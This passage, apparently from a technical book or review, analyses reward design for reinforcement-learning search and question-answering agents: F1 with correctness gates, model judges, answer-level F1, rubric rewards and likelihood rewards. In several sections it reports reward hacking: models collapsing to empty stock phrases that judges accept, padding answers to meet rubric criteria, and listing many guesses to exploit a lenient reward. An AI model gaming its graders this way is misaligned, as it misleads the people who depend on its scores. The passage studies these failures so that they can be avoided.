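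This can happen because the reward is a sum. If every attempt at a question is wrong and shares no words with the reference, F1 is 0 for the whole group, and $A$ alone determines which attempts training favours. A wrong answer copied from a passage gets the same grounding reward as a right one. On questions it can't answer, the agent therefore learns only to increase $A$. Verma writes that it learned to "search a lot", but the recorded figure of about one search per question is more consistent with the penalties. One search gives the agent a passage to copy from with the smallest penalty, though it is often too few for a multi-hop question.

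The 6.9-point drop at step 1,000 is uncertain. Verma's early evaluations used about 36 questions per dataset. If this one did the same for the six datasets in Verma's main comparison, the drop would have a margin of error of about 8 points, or somewhat less if both tests used the same questions. The timeline also gives no answer lengths or separate F1, so some of the drop could come from longer answers. Sampling error and longer answers are less likely to explain the collapse at step 1,302.

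Verma concludes from the second collapse that the reward's structure was to blame, since a longer limit hadn't helped. That rules out the limit as the cause, but not every other cause. Other runs of the same agent failed because its next-word probabilities became too concentrated for it to keep trying alternatives.

### The correctness gate

Verma's repair multiplies the behaviour terms by a number that depends on F1:

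$$r = F_1 + g(F_1)\,A, \qquad g(F_1) = \frac{F_1}{1+e^{-F_1}}$$

The multiplier $g$ is the gate, which scales the behaviour terms according to F1. It is 0 when F1 is 0, so an answer with no overlap earns nothing for good behaviour. It rises to 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1.

The question about Nigeria's capital from the last section shows the effect. The reference is "12 December 1991". Suppose that $A$ is 0.4 for an attempt with one search and an answer copied from a passage, and −0.2 for an attempt with several repeated searches:

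| Answer | Behaviour | F1 | $A$ | Reward without gate | Reward with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 (wrong) | tidy | 0 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 1991 (right but incomplete) | repeated searches | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| 12 December 1976 (wrong) | tidy | 0.67 | 0.4 | 1.07 | 0.84 |
| 12 December 1991 (right) | tidy | 1 | 0.4 | 1.40 | 1.29 |

The tidy wrong answer "1976" scores higher than the incomplete right one without the correctness gate, but lower with it. "12 December 1976" still ranks second with the gate, which gives it 0.18 for its behaviour. Despite its name, the gate depends on word overlap, so it misjudges which answers are right just as F1 does.

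The gate also switches off the penalties. An attempt with no overlap scores 0 whether the agent searched once or twenty times, so the reward doesn't discourage pointless searching on questions the agent always fails. Later in the book, Verma recommends always penalizing malformed commands and repeated actions, and gating only the rewards for efficiency and style.

The advantage of a smooth gate over an on-off switch is that attempts with partial overlap still get different rewards for different behaviour, so the agent can learn from them before it gets any answer fully right. If nearly all attempts have an F1 of 0, though, the gate stays shut and the agent learns nothing, as Verma acknowledges. Verma prefers the smooth gate partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but this doesn't help policy-gradient methods, which use the reward only as a number.

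### Did the gate help?

Verma tested the parts of the reward by removing or changing them one at a time. The full version also used Clip-Cov, a method that holds back updates on the words whose probabilities are concentrating fastest.

| Change to the full version | Result |
|---|---|
| F1 alone, without behaviour terms | searched far too much and collapsed; stopped near step 600 |
| No gate | kept running, but got worse |
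| No Clip-Cov | kept running, with unstable accuracy |
| Gate fixed at a constant value | the worst of the four, in Verma's ranking |

The version without a gate did not collapse, although Verma blames the ungated sum for the original collapse. Clip-Cov may have prevented it this time. Verma interprets the tests as showing that the gate improves the agent's learning but is not what prevents collapse.

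The gate's effect on exact match is unclear because two evaluations of the best gated agent disagree. It averaged 30.8% in one and 23.1% in a later one, both with 500 questions per dataset. That 7.7-point difference is larger than the 6.9-point fall that first revealed the problem. The ungated agent scored 26.8% at step 500, so the gated agent looks better in the first evaluation and worse in the second. Verma leaves the conflict unresolved but lists possible causes, including different search-tool descriptions and different ways of extracting the answer.

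*QuarkMedSearch* (2026), which trained a search agent for medical questions, gives better evidence for gating the format reward on correctness. When the agent could earn a small format reward on every attempt, its format score climbed steadily while its correctness fluctuated without improving. When only correct answers earned the format reward, both rose. In experiments by Jin and colleagues, however, a format reward that wrong answers could also earn usually helped, especially with base models, which still had to learn the format.

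Verma also tried rescaling each reward term separately within a group before adding them. None of the four versions beat the gated agent. Rescaling gives every term the same spread, so avoiding a repeated query can count as much as getting the answer right.

### The stricter gate in SAAS

The search agent in *SAAS* has an on-off gate. Its reward is

$$r = F_1 + [F_1 = 1]\, r_{\text{search}}$$

where the bracket is 1 for a perfect score and 0 otherwise. The search term is never positive. It takes a fixed amount $\alpha$ off for each unnecessary search, so only perfect answers pay for searching too much.

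To identify unnecessary searches, the training program has the agent attempt each question with and without the search engine. If enough attempts without it succeed, every search counts as unnecessary. If only attempts with it succeed, the unnecessary searches are those beyond the fewest used in any successful attempt. Otherwise, there is no penalty. The program repeats this comparison as the agent changes, because the share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300.

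A preliminary experiment shows why a gate seemed necessary. When every search carried a fixed penalty, regardless of the answer, the agent searched much less, its accuracy fell below that of an agent trained without the penalty, and training collapsed around step 250. An agent rewarded only for its answer searched too much. By step 50 it searched on almost every question, and later about half its searches came after it already had enough evidence. Verma's agents behaved similarly, searching about once per question under the ungated penalties and far too often under F1 alone.

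The strict gate has an odd side effect. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the agent makes three unnecessary searches. The perfect answer "12 December 1991" earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, while "December 1991" pays no penalty and earns its full F1 of 0.8. In general, a near miss beats a perfect answer after the same $n$ unnecessary searches if

$$\alpha n > 1 - F_1(\text{near miss})$$

Verma's smooth gate avoids this as long as the behaviour terms total about −1.08 or more, because the reward then always rises with F1. In *SAAS*, a small $\alpha$ makes the problem rare. The method also leaves out the search term until F1 training stops improving the agent's validation results, by which time the agent has learned to use the search engine.

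The finished agents searched less without losing much accuracy. The 7-billion-parameter *SAAS* agent averaged 48.7% accuracy with 0.97 searches per question, compared with 49.8% and 2.19 searches for the most accurate rival. The 3-billion-parameter version had the highest accuracy of its size, at 45.8%, and made the fewest searches, at 1.13 per question.

### When right answers get longer

In a sample entry from Verma's logs, an agent searched for the capital of Burkina Faso and gave an answer beginning "Ouagadougou is the capital". The answer is correct but scores 0 on exact match and 0.31 on F1. Verma's gate would be only 0.18 for this answer, so the agent would also lose most of its reward for good behaviour.

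If training makes such answers more common, average scores fall even though the agent knows as much as before. Suppose an agent answers 100 questions with two-word references and gets 40 right, all in exactly the reference's words. Its wrong answers are also two words long and share none with the reference. Here are three ways its F1 could fall from 40 to 25:

| Agent | Right answers | EM | F1 | CEM | Words per answer | Questions answered |
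|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 2 | 100% |
| Writes three quarters of its answers as six-word sentences | 40 | 10 | 25 | 40 | 5 | 100% |
| Makes more mistakes | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 2 | 100% |
| Stops answering some questions | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 2 | 62.5% |

F1 does not distinguish the three agents. The wordier agent scores worst on exact match, although it is the only one that hasn't lost any right answers.

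Longer answers are a particular risk when the reward doesn't depend on the reference's wording. In *SanSi*, Gan, Lee and Kang (2026) trained a text generator whose only reward came from the verdicts of SanSi, a model that chooses between given options instead of writing text. The share of correct answers rose from 37.0% to 52.1%. Such a reward gives the generator no direct reason to match the length or phrasing of a reference it never sees, so overlap scores could miss part of such an improvement.

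### Measurements that tell the cases apart

Answer length is the easiest thing to check. If answers grow while exact match falls much faster than F1, extra words are a likely cause of the gap, as with the wordier agent in the table. Longer answers don't prove this, because an agent can become wordier and less accurate at the same time.

Cover exact match helps distinguish those two changes. If it holds steady while the other scores fall, the references are still in the answers. But it can also give credit to an answer that lists the reference among several candidates or negates it with "not".

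The share of questions answered shows whether the agent has stopped answering, as it did in the experiments of Xu and colleagues. Problems in the evaluation can also cause missing answers. One of Verma's models for school mathematics looked broken when the test program cut off its output after 512 tokens and used a loose rule to find the answer. It scored 90.5% with the written-out reasoning turned off, a limit of 2,048 tokens and a strict rule. It is therefore worth checking untruncated outputs before blaming the training.

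None of these numbers measures whether an answer is right. To find that out, a person or a reliable model judge has to grade a sample of answers for meaning, ideally without knowing which version of the agent wrote each one. The sample must be large enough to detect the change in question. For an accuracy near 50%, Verma gives margins of error of 16.3 percentage points with 36 questions, 9.8 with 100 and 4.4 with 500.

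Grading both versions on the same questions gives a more precise comparison from a small sample. If 30 out of 200 questions go from right to wrong and 10 go from wrong to right, accuracy has fallen by 10 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points. Measuring a fall from 40% to 30% on two separate samples of 200 would give a margin of about 9 points. The paired margin is smaller because the 160 questions whose grades didn't change add almost no noise.

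Reading the failed attempts can also show what to fix. Verma found that many misses on Natural Questions came from models that had the right evidence but extracted the answer badly. Many misses on PopQA, a set of questions about obscure subjects, came from searches that never found the fact. A tighter answer format could fix some of the extraction errors but none of the search failures. In the attempts that Jayadas and colleagues inspected, the most common remaining failure was not finding the fact that links one step of a multi-hop question to the next, and none of their three rewards fixed it.

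## Search agents rewarded for whole answers or by a model judge

Correctness gates and penalties change the terms around F1 but don't fix its errors about which answers are right. One group instead replaced F1 with a model judge's verdict, and another kept the F1 formula but counted whole answers rather than words.

### F1 against a model judge

Wan and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to search the live web, read pages and give a short answer. They first used GRPO with F1 as the reward, then repeated the training with only the reward changed, to a right-or-wrong verdict from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. They ran each version three times.

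The judge-trained agent did better, but the paper shows the gain only in learning curves, without a number. The F1-trained agent averaged 61.4% on ten test sets. Using the judge, switching from GRPO to a similar method called RLOO, and improving the training questions together raised this to 69.9%. Letting the agent recover from malformed commands during testing raised it another 1.2 points, to 71.1%. RLOO and the better questions also raised the learning curves, so the judge's share must be smaller than 8.5 points.

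Wan and colleagues also tried a small reward for wrong answers in a valid format, which made almost no difference. Their starting model was already instruction-tuned, so the result is consistent with Jin and colleagues' finding that format rewards help base models most.

### Errors that a judge can avoid

Some of the F1 errors described earlier came from Wan and colleagues' collection. These are others, with Gemini Flash, a larger relative of the training judge, deciding which answers were right:

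| Question | Reference | Agent's answer | F1 | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topological invariant group of a physical model | $2\mathbb{Z}$ | $\mathbb{Z}_2$ | 1 | wrong |
| Poincaré polynomial | $1 + 3x + 6x^2 + 8x^3 + \dots$ | $1 + x + x^2 + x^3 + \dots$ | 0.82 | wrong |
| BAFTA Best Actor 2015 | eddieredmayne | Eddie Redmayne | 0 | right |
| Leader of the wolf pack | akele | Akela | 0 | right |
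| Who makes decisions in an autocracy | one person | Autocrat | 0 | right |

The first row is the worst case for training. $2\mathbb{Z}$ is the set of even integers and $\mathbb{Z}_2$ is the integers modulo 2, but both expressions contain the same symbols, so the wrong answer gets full marks and no other attempt in its group can score higher.

In the rows about the actor and the wolf, the error is in the reference. A judge can recognise a mistyped name, whereas F1 compares the words exactly as typed. The last row is more debatable, since "Autocrat" does little more than repeat the question. A judge applies its own standard of what counts as an answer instead of word overlap, and people may not always share that standard.

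### Could the gain be a shared bias?

Gemini Flash also graded the test answers, so the judge-trained agent was tested on almost the same measure it was trained on. The two judges agreed on 1,148 of 1,176 answers (97.62%). If both make the same mistakes, training could teach the agent to exploit them, which would also raise its test score.

A constant error rate can't produce such a gain. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty automatic graders, give the relevant arithmetic. Let $a$ be an agent's true accuracy, $\rho^+$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and $\rho^-$ the share of right answers that it rejects. The measured accuracy is

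$$m = a(1-\rho^-) + (1-a)\rho^+ = \rho^+ + (1-\rho^+-\rho^-)\,a$$

If the judge accepts 4% of wrong answers ($\rho^+$) and rejects 6% of correct ones ($\rho^-$), true accuracies of 60% and 65% are measured as 58% and 62.5%, so the judge shrinks the gap from 5 points to 4.5. Measured accuracy can rise without a real improvement only if the error rates change during training. For example, if the agent stays at 60% but learns to phrase its wrong answers so that the judge accepts 14% of them, its measured accuracy rises from 58% to 62%.

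Wan and colleagues examined the 28 disagreements by hand. Flash-Lite was wrong in 15 of them and Flash in 13, so the cheaper judge was about as reliable on these cases. But examining disagreements can't reveal mistakes that both judges make. To address this, Wan and colleagues checked 100 verdicts by hand. A sample of that size can expose a large shared bias but easily miss a small one. Even if all 100 verdicts were right, the true error rate could be as high as 3%.

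Another of their experiments may be better evidence, although they present it as a way to save money. They replaced Flash-Lite with GPT-5 Nano, an even cheaper model from OpenAI, and the results were about the same. If the gain had depended on quirks of Google's models, it should have shrunk. The result doesn't rule out mistakes common to all language models. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges made such similar errors that together they were worth only about two independent votes.

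### What a judge costs

Counting shared words takes almost no computation, while a model judge has to process every answer. Wan and colleagues' agent makes eight attempts at each of 64 questions per training step, which requires 512 verdicts. Over 320 steps, the limit in their experiments, the judge gives about 164,000 verdicts. If each takes 500 tokens and the judge costs $0.10 per million tokens, roughly the price of a small model in 2025, judging the whole run costs about $8.

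This cost is small compared with the agent's other expenses. Each time the agent opens a web page, another language model summarises up to 20,000 tokens of text, 40 times the assumed length of a verdict. Saving money is therefore a weak reason to use F1 for web agents, though a stronger one for models that answer without searching.

Losing partial credit may be a bigger problem. Each verdict is either 0 or 1, and on many of Wan and colleagues' questions all eight attempts got the same verdict, so the agent learned nothing from those questions. They then sampled 256 attempts per question and kept only questions of medium difficulty, meaning that 2.5% to 10% of answers were right for the harder of their two sources and 2.5% to 50% for the easier one. An agent that answers a question correctly 2.5% of the time has only an 18% chance of giving both right and wrong answers in eight attempts. The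 chance is 57% at 10% and 99% at 50%.

The filter takes a lot of compute. Cleaning left roughly 12,000 questions, so making 256 attempts at each would require about three million attempts, about 18 times as many as in a 320-step training run.

### How judges get exploited

Model judges tend to make more dangerous mistakes than strict rules do. Gupta and Joshi found that rule-based checkers err mostly by rejecting right answers, while model judges lean towards accepting wrong ones. On one set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

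A judge's error rate matters less than whether the model can learn to cause the errors. Random errors mostly slow training. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, versus 75.9% with correct rewards.

A judge's errors can ruin a training run when they depend on the text of the answer. Some judges approve answers that contain only a stock opening phrase or nothing. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which 94% of the outputs became the same empty phrase. In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into blank answers. F1 is not vulnerable to this exploit, because a blank answer always scores 0.

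### Questions with several right answers

Replacing F1 with a judge doesn't help if the reference is only one of several right answers. One question in Wan and colleagues' data asks where in Thailand *The Beach* was filmed. The reference is the island of Koh Phi Phi, but the crew also filmed in Phuket, Bangkok and Khao Yai National Park. A judge that compares "Phuket" with the reference will correctly mark them as different, and the agent will get no reward. Wan and colleagues removed such questions from their data.

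Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *A²Search*, kept them and added the missing answers. They had five existing search agents attempt about 50,000 questions, 16 times each, and collected answers that differed from the reference. Four language models then checked whether the search results supported each answer, and an answer needed three votes to stay. Two of the paper's authors agreed with 96 of 100 answers accepted this way, and with 64 of 100 when only one vote was required.

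This produced extra answers for 19% of the questions. The share was highest, at 27.6%, in MuSiQue, the multi-hop set that Jayadas and colleagues used for training. When a question has more than one right answer, a reward based on a single reference penalizes correct answers that differ from it.

### F1 over whole answers

Zhang and colleagues' agent may give several answers to one question. The reward counts how many of them exactly match a reference answer or a listed alternative spelling. With $h$ matches, $n$ answers given and $m$ reference answers,

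$$P = \frac{h}{n}, \qquad R = \frac{h}{m}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2h}{n+m}$$

This is the formula from the introduction with answers in place of words. The reward also depends on the format:

$$r = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0.1 & \text{if the format is valid and } h = 0 \\ 1 - 0.4\,(1 - F_1) & \text{if the format is valid and } h > 0 \end{cases}$$

One MuSiQue question asks who owns the record label of the performer of "What Kind of Love". The singer, Rodney Crowell, recorded for more than one label, so the references are Warner Music Group and Sony Music Entertainment. Suppose an agent also considers Universal Music Group, which is wrong:

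| Answers given | Precision | Recall | Answer-level F1 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warner, Sony | 2/2 | 2/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Warner, Sony, Universal | 2/3 | 2/2 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| Warner | 1/1 | 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Warner, Universal | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Universal | 0/1 | 0/2 | 0 | 0.10 |

The table shortens the names, but the agent has to give them in full. Under word-level F1, "Universal Music Group" would score 0.67 because it shares "Music Group" with Warner's full name. Under answer-level F1, it matches nothing and gets only the 0.1 for format. A shared surname or year also earns nothing, so "Laurel McGraw Wagner" and "12 December 1976" lose the 0.67 they got under word-level F1. Each extra wrong guess still lowers precision.

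The reward works poorly when reference answers differ only in detail. Another question asks where an Ottoman consort's husband died, and the references are Constantinople and Çırağan Palace, which is in Constantinople. An agent that names only the city has answered the question, but it gets 0.87, as if it had missed half the answer.

### Results, and a cheap way to hedge

Zhang and colleagues trained a second agent on the same questions with only the original references. It gives one answer per question. The table shows average answer-level F1, in percent, on four multi-hop test sets and four general ones:

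| Training | Multi-hop, 3 billion | General, 3 billion | Multi-hop, 7 billion | General, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single references | 35.8 | 45.2 | 44.4 | 52.6 |
| All known answers | 43.1 | 49.9 | 48.4 | 55.0 |

The agent trained on all known answers did better than the single-reference agent in every column. On the multi-hop sets, its larger version found 51.2% of the reference answers in one attempt, while the single-reference agent found 49.8% in three.

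Some of the gain may come from hedging, because the reward charges less for an extra guess than plain F1 does. If a question has one reference, a list of $k$ answers that includes it earns $0.6 + 0.8/(k+1)$, and a list that misses it earns 0.1. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the agent's two best candidates are right. Naming one gives an average reward of $0.1 + 0.9\,p_1$, and naming both gives about $0.1 + 0.77\,(p_1 + p_2)$. The second guess pays if

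$$p_2 > 0.17\,p_1$$

Under plain F1, the second candidate had to be at least half as likely as the first.

Under GRPO, the penalty for extra guesses depends on how hard the question is. If every attempt in a group contains a right answer, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor of 0.4, and the penalty is as large as under plain F1. On harder questions, where some attempts earn only 0.1, the difference between including a right answer and missing it outweighs the penalty, so GRPO favors long lists of guesses.

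The 7-billion-parameter agent's behaviour fits this. Zhang and colleagues used their checking procedure to estimate how many test questions have more than one right answer. The agent gave several answers far more often than that:

| Test set | Questions with several right answers | Questions to which the agent gave several answers |
|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 19.7% | 47.1% |
| HotpotQA | 11.1% | 27.8% |
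| 2Wiki | 8.6% | 21.2% |
| Bamboogle | 8.0% | 13.6% |

The procedure can miss valid answers, so the figures in the first column are probably too low, but they would have to be off by more than half to close most of these gaps. On MuSiQue, the hardest of the four datasets for this agent, it gave more than three answers to 6.9% of the questions. Those lists must have averaged about 11 answers to produce the reported average of 2.26 per question. The 3-billion-parameter agent almost never gave more than three.

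Zhang and colleagues interpret the varying number of answers as sensitivity to ambiguity. That is probably part of the explanation, since the agent gave the most answers on the most ambiguous set. The fairest test is AmbigQA, for which people wrote down the valid answers, 2.1 per question on average. The larger agent scored 48.1 on it and the single-reference agent scored 44.6, so the advantage doesn't depend on test sets with incomplete references.

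### Restoring precision in rubric rewards

Longer answers often have no reference. Researchers then use a rubric, a list of criteria for one prompt, such as "mentions when to see a doctor". A judge decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is their weighted share of the total. This is a recall score, and like cover exact match it doesn't penalize extra text.

A better judge solves only part of the problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions with a weak judge and with a strong one. They checked the results with three leading models from different companies, so the check did not rely on a single model family. During training, the share of criteria newly credited by the weak judge that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the strong judge, it stayed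 between 15% and 21%. Even so, judges that graded the answers without a rubric preferred the model from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, added precision to the rubric reward. Their method, FORK, splits an answer into sentences and defines precision as the share of sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. Each rubric criterion has one unit of credit, divided equally among the sentences that address it, so three sentences that repeat the same point get a third each. A sentence counts as necessary if its total credit reaches a threshold set by the judge. The reward is the harmonic mean of this precision and the rubric score, which serves as recall.

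These are the results for a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with GPT-5.4 as the grader:

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Length compared with the start | Preferred to the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | 1 | – |
| Rubric only | 35.7 | 25.5 | 3.8 times | 3.1% |
| Rubric with criteria against padding and errors | 37.6 | 27.6 | 3.5 times | 4.3% |
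| FORK | 32.5 | 53.2 | 1.5 times | 68.0% |

(The paper's abstract contrasts the 68.0% with 10.6%, but that figure belongs to a method that adds new criteria during training.)

When asked whether allergies cause coughing, the model trained on the rubric alone answered, signed off with "Stay well!" and then started again several times. Adding a criterion that told the judge to penalise padding barely helped, presumably because the model could fail that criterion and make up for it on others. The harmonic mean prevents this because a very low precision sharply lowers the whole score. When Ryu and colleagues used a simple average instead, recall fell to 26.2 while precision rose only to 55.3. Giving recall somewhat more weight in the harmonic mean brought recall back to 35.8, as high as with the rubric alone, with a precision of 49.0.

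The credit scheme may matter less than the precision term itself. In a simpler version of FORK, the judge was just asked which sentences were necessary. GPT-5.4 preferred this version's answers to the starting model's in 44.0% of cases, compared with 68.0% for FORK. But with a differently worded instruction to GPT-5.4, the two versions scored almost the same, 84.6% and 84.8%.

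## Rewarding the likelihood of the reference answer instead

F1, exact match and model judges all score an answer the model has written. Since 2025, several groups have instead tried rewarding the probability that the model assigns to the reference answer after reasoning about the question. This reward incorporates the likelihood training that DCN+ needed alongside its F1 reward, and it changes which behaviour is optimal.

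### What each objective makes optimal

Let $q(y^*)$ be the probability that $y^*$ is the reference, given everything the model has to go on, and let $p(y)$ be the model's probability of writing $y$. The expected F1 is

$$J(p) = \sum_y p(y)\, s(y), \qquad s(y) = \sum_{y^*} q(y^*)\, F_1(y, y^*)$$

The average score $s(y)$ of each text doesn't depend on the model, so $J$ is an average of fixed scores, weighted by the model's probabilities. A weighted average can't exceed its largest item, so $J$ is highest when all the probability is on the text with the highest $s(y)$. If several texts tie for the highest score, any split of the probability among them is equally good.

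Likelihood training maximises a different quantity:

$$\sum_{y^*} q(y^*) \log p(y^*) = -H(q) - \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ doesn't depend on the model, and the divergence is zero only when $p = q$, so the best model under this objective reproduces the true distribution of answers.

The difference shows when "April 1912" and "May 1912" are equally likely to be the reference:

| What the model writes | Average F1 | Average EM | Average log-likelihood |
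|---|---|---|---|
| Always "April 1912" | 0.75 | 0.5 | −∞ |
| "April 1912" 90% of the time, "May 1912" 10% | 0.75 | 0.5 | −1.20 |
| Each of them half the time | 0.75 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| Always "April May 1912" | 0.80 | 0 | −∞ |

F1 is highest for the garbled answer with both months and gives the other three policies the same score. Log-likelihood is highest for the even split.

Matching the true distribution lowers accuracy if the model samples its answers at random. Suppose the right answer has a 60% chance of being April and a 40% chance of being May. A model that always names April is right 60% of the time, but one that names April 60% of the time and May 40% is right only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time. If each model gives its most probable answer instead, both name April and are equally accurate.

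### From reasoning to reward

The newer methods apply this idea to models that reason before they answer:

1. The model reads the question $x$ and writes its reasoning $z$.
2. The training program appends the reference answer $y^*$, in place of any answer the model wrote itself.
3. The model processes the combined text once, which gives a probability $\pi_t$ for each of the reference's $T$ tokens.
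4. The program turns these probabilities into a reward for the reasoning.

There are four common ways to do the last step. The table applies them to a 50-token reference, first with every token at a probability of 0.80 and then with every token at 0.85:

| Reward | Formula | Tokens at 0.80 | Tokens at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | $\prod_t \pi_t$ | 0.000014 | 0.0003 |
| Log-probability | $\sum_t \log \pi_t$ | −11.2 | −8.1 |
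| Average token probability | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \pi_t$ | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Average token log-probability | $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log \pi_t$ | −0.22 | −0.16 |

If reasoning raises the probability of every token in a 50-token reference from 0.80 to 0.85, the whole reference becomes 21 times as probable. Its probability still rises by less than 0.0003, whereas its log-probability rises by about 3. Rewarding the probability therefore barely changes the weights unless the training method rescales its rewards. For a two-token reference, the same improvement would raise the probability from 0.64 to 0.72, so the problem is specific to long answers.

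### Plain probability is expected exact match

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, reward the plain probability in a method called VeriFree. They show that it equals the exact-match score the model would get on average if it finished the same reasoning many times:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, z)}\big[\mathbf{1}(y = y^*)\big] = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x, z)\, \mathbf{1}(y = y^*) = p_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$$

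Only one term of the sum is nonzero, so the program can compute the average without sampling any answers. This doesn't work for F1, because many texts earn partial credit and the sum would have to include all of them.

The two rewards have the same average but different amounts of noise. If a piece of reasoning leads to the reference answer 20% of the time, exact match gives 0 or 1 depending on which answer is sampled, while the probability reward is always 0.2. Zhou and colleagues prove that the gradient estimate from the probability reward never has higher variance than the one from exact match. The probability reward also separates attempts that would all score 0 under exact match, which is useful for weak models like the small search agents of Jayadas and colleagues.

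This reward is stricter than the usual exact match in one respect. The usual exact match normalises the text first, so it ignores capital letters and a missing "the", but the probability in the formula is that of one exact sequence of tokens.

Zhou and colleagues tested VeriFree by training three Qwen3 base models on about 61,000 questions whose answers had fewer than seven tokens. They compared it with training on a reward from a 1.5-billion-parameter model judge. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, VeriFree scored 46.9% against 47.0% for the judge-based reward at 1.7 billion parameters, 63.5% against 63.0% at 4 billion, and 67.2% against 65.9% at 8 billion. Because the test is multiple-choice, it can't measure whether the models rely too heavily on the wording of their reference answers.

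Gupta and Joshi describe the choice between the two rewards as a choice between two kinds of error. A model judge accepts some wrong answers, while VeriFree, like exact match, gives no credit to correct answers worded differently from the reference. Zhou and colleagues tried to reduce the second kind of error by adding equivalent answers to a set of mathematics problems, but this helped only slightly.

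### Where ordinary likelihood training enters the gradient

F1 is a fixed number once the model has written its answer. A likelihood reward depends on the model's weights, so its gradient has an extra term. With the log-probability as the reward and a baseline $b$, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\big(\log p_\theta(y^* \mid x, z) - b\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid x) \;+\; \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\Big]$$

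The term with $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid x)$ is a policy-gradient update. It makes the sampled reasoning more likely if the likelihood of the reference answer after that reasoning was above the baseline. The term with $\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)$ is ordinary likelihood training on the reference answer, with the model's own reasoning as part of the input.

For the plain probability, the gradient is

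$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\big(p_\theta(y^* \mid x, z) - b\big)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(z \mid x) \;+\; p_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\Big]$$

When the reward is the plain probability of the reference answer, the likelihood term is weighted by that probability, which Zhou and colleagues consider an advantage. In their example, the model's reasoning ends with 7 apples, but the correct answer is 6. If "6" has a probability of 0.02 at that point, the plain-probability reward trains the model to write "6" with a weight of only 0.02. The log-probability reward does so with full weight, which might teach the model to disregard its own reasoning. They offer this as one explanation for the weaker results of earlier methods based on the log-probability.

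### Short answers, long answers and vanishing reasoning

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (February 2026) compared all four rewards in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. They trained two chat models with 3 billion parameters each, Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5, using four datasets. MATH and DeepScaleR contain mathematics problems with short answers. NuminaProof and Alpaca have long answers, which are proofs in NuminaProof and responses to general instructions in Alpaca.

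The table shows the percentage of short answers that were correct when the model always chose its most probable next token. The exact-match runs also gave a tenth of the full reward for a wrong answer in the right format.

| Training | MATH, Llama | MATH, Qwen | DeepScaleR, Llama | DeepScaleR, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1 | 21.2 | 10.1 | 14.0 |
| Likelihood training, no reasoning | 14.4 | 18.3 | 9.9 | 11.5 |
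| Exact match | 42.7 | 55.9 | 28.6 | 38.3 |
| Probability | 44.2 | 56.5 | 31.8 | 38.7 |
| Average token probability | 44.0 | 57.4 | 30.8 | 39.2 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 56.8 | 32.4 | 37.9 |
| Average token log-probability | 43.7 | 56.1 | 32.2 | 38.1 |

The likelihood rewards beat exact match in 14 of the 16 comparisons, but mostly by a point or two, and each figure averages only two runs. The log-probability reward did about as well as the plain probability. Zhou and colleagues suspected that the log-probability reward's full-weight likelihood term damages reasoning, but no damage is visible in these results.

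When the models sampled their answers at random, the log-probability reward did worse. Llama's success rate on MATH was 34.7% with that reward, compared with 41.4% for both exact match and the plain probability. But the log-probability lowered the reference answers' perplexity to 2.2, compared with 13.9 for exact match and 7.1 for the plain probability. Both results are expected from the rewards' optima. Raising the right answer's probability from 0% to 1% barely increases the average exact-match reward but greatly increases the log-probability reward, so a model trained on the log-probability keeps some probability on every plausible answer.

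For the long answers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured the perplexity of the references. These are Llama's results, with the length of its reasoning in tokens, including a few for formatting:

| Training | NuminaProof, perplexity | NuminaProof, reasoning | Alpaca, perplexity | Alpaca, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 474 | 3.85 | 134 |
| Probability | 3.62 | 470 | 4.84 | 59 |
| Average token probability | 3.05 | 9 | 2.59 | 9 |
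| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 | 2.56 | 14 |
| Likelihood training, no reasoning | 3.04 | 5 | 2.56 | 5 |

Rewarding the plain probability did not improve the model on proofs and made it worse on Alpaca. Qwen's perplexity on Alpaca did improve with this reward, from 4.04 to 3.66, but far less than with the others. Rewarding the log-probability matched likelihood training on both long and short answers, but it did so by nearly eliminating the reasoning, which made it effectively the same as likelihood training. Perplexity is also almost the same quantity as the reward, and nobody graded the proofs or responses, so these results can't show whether the answers got better.

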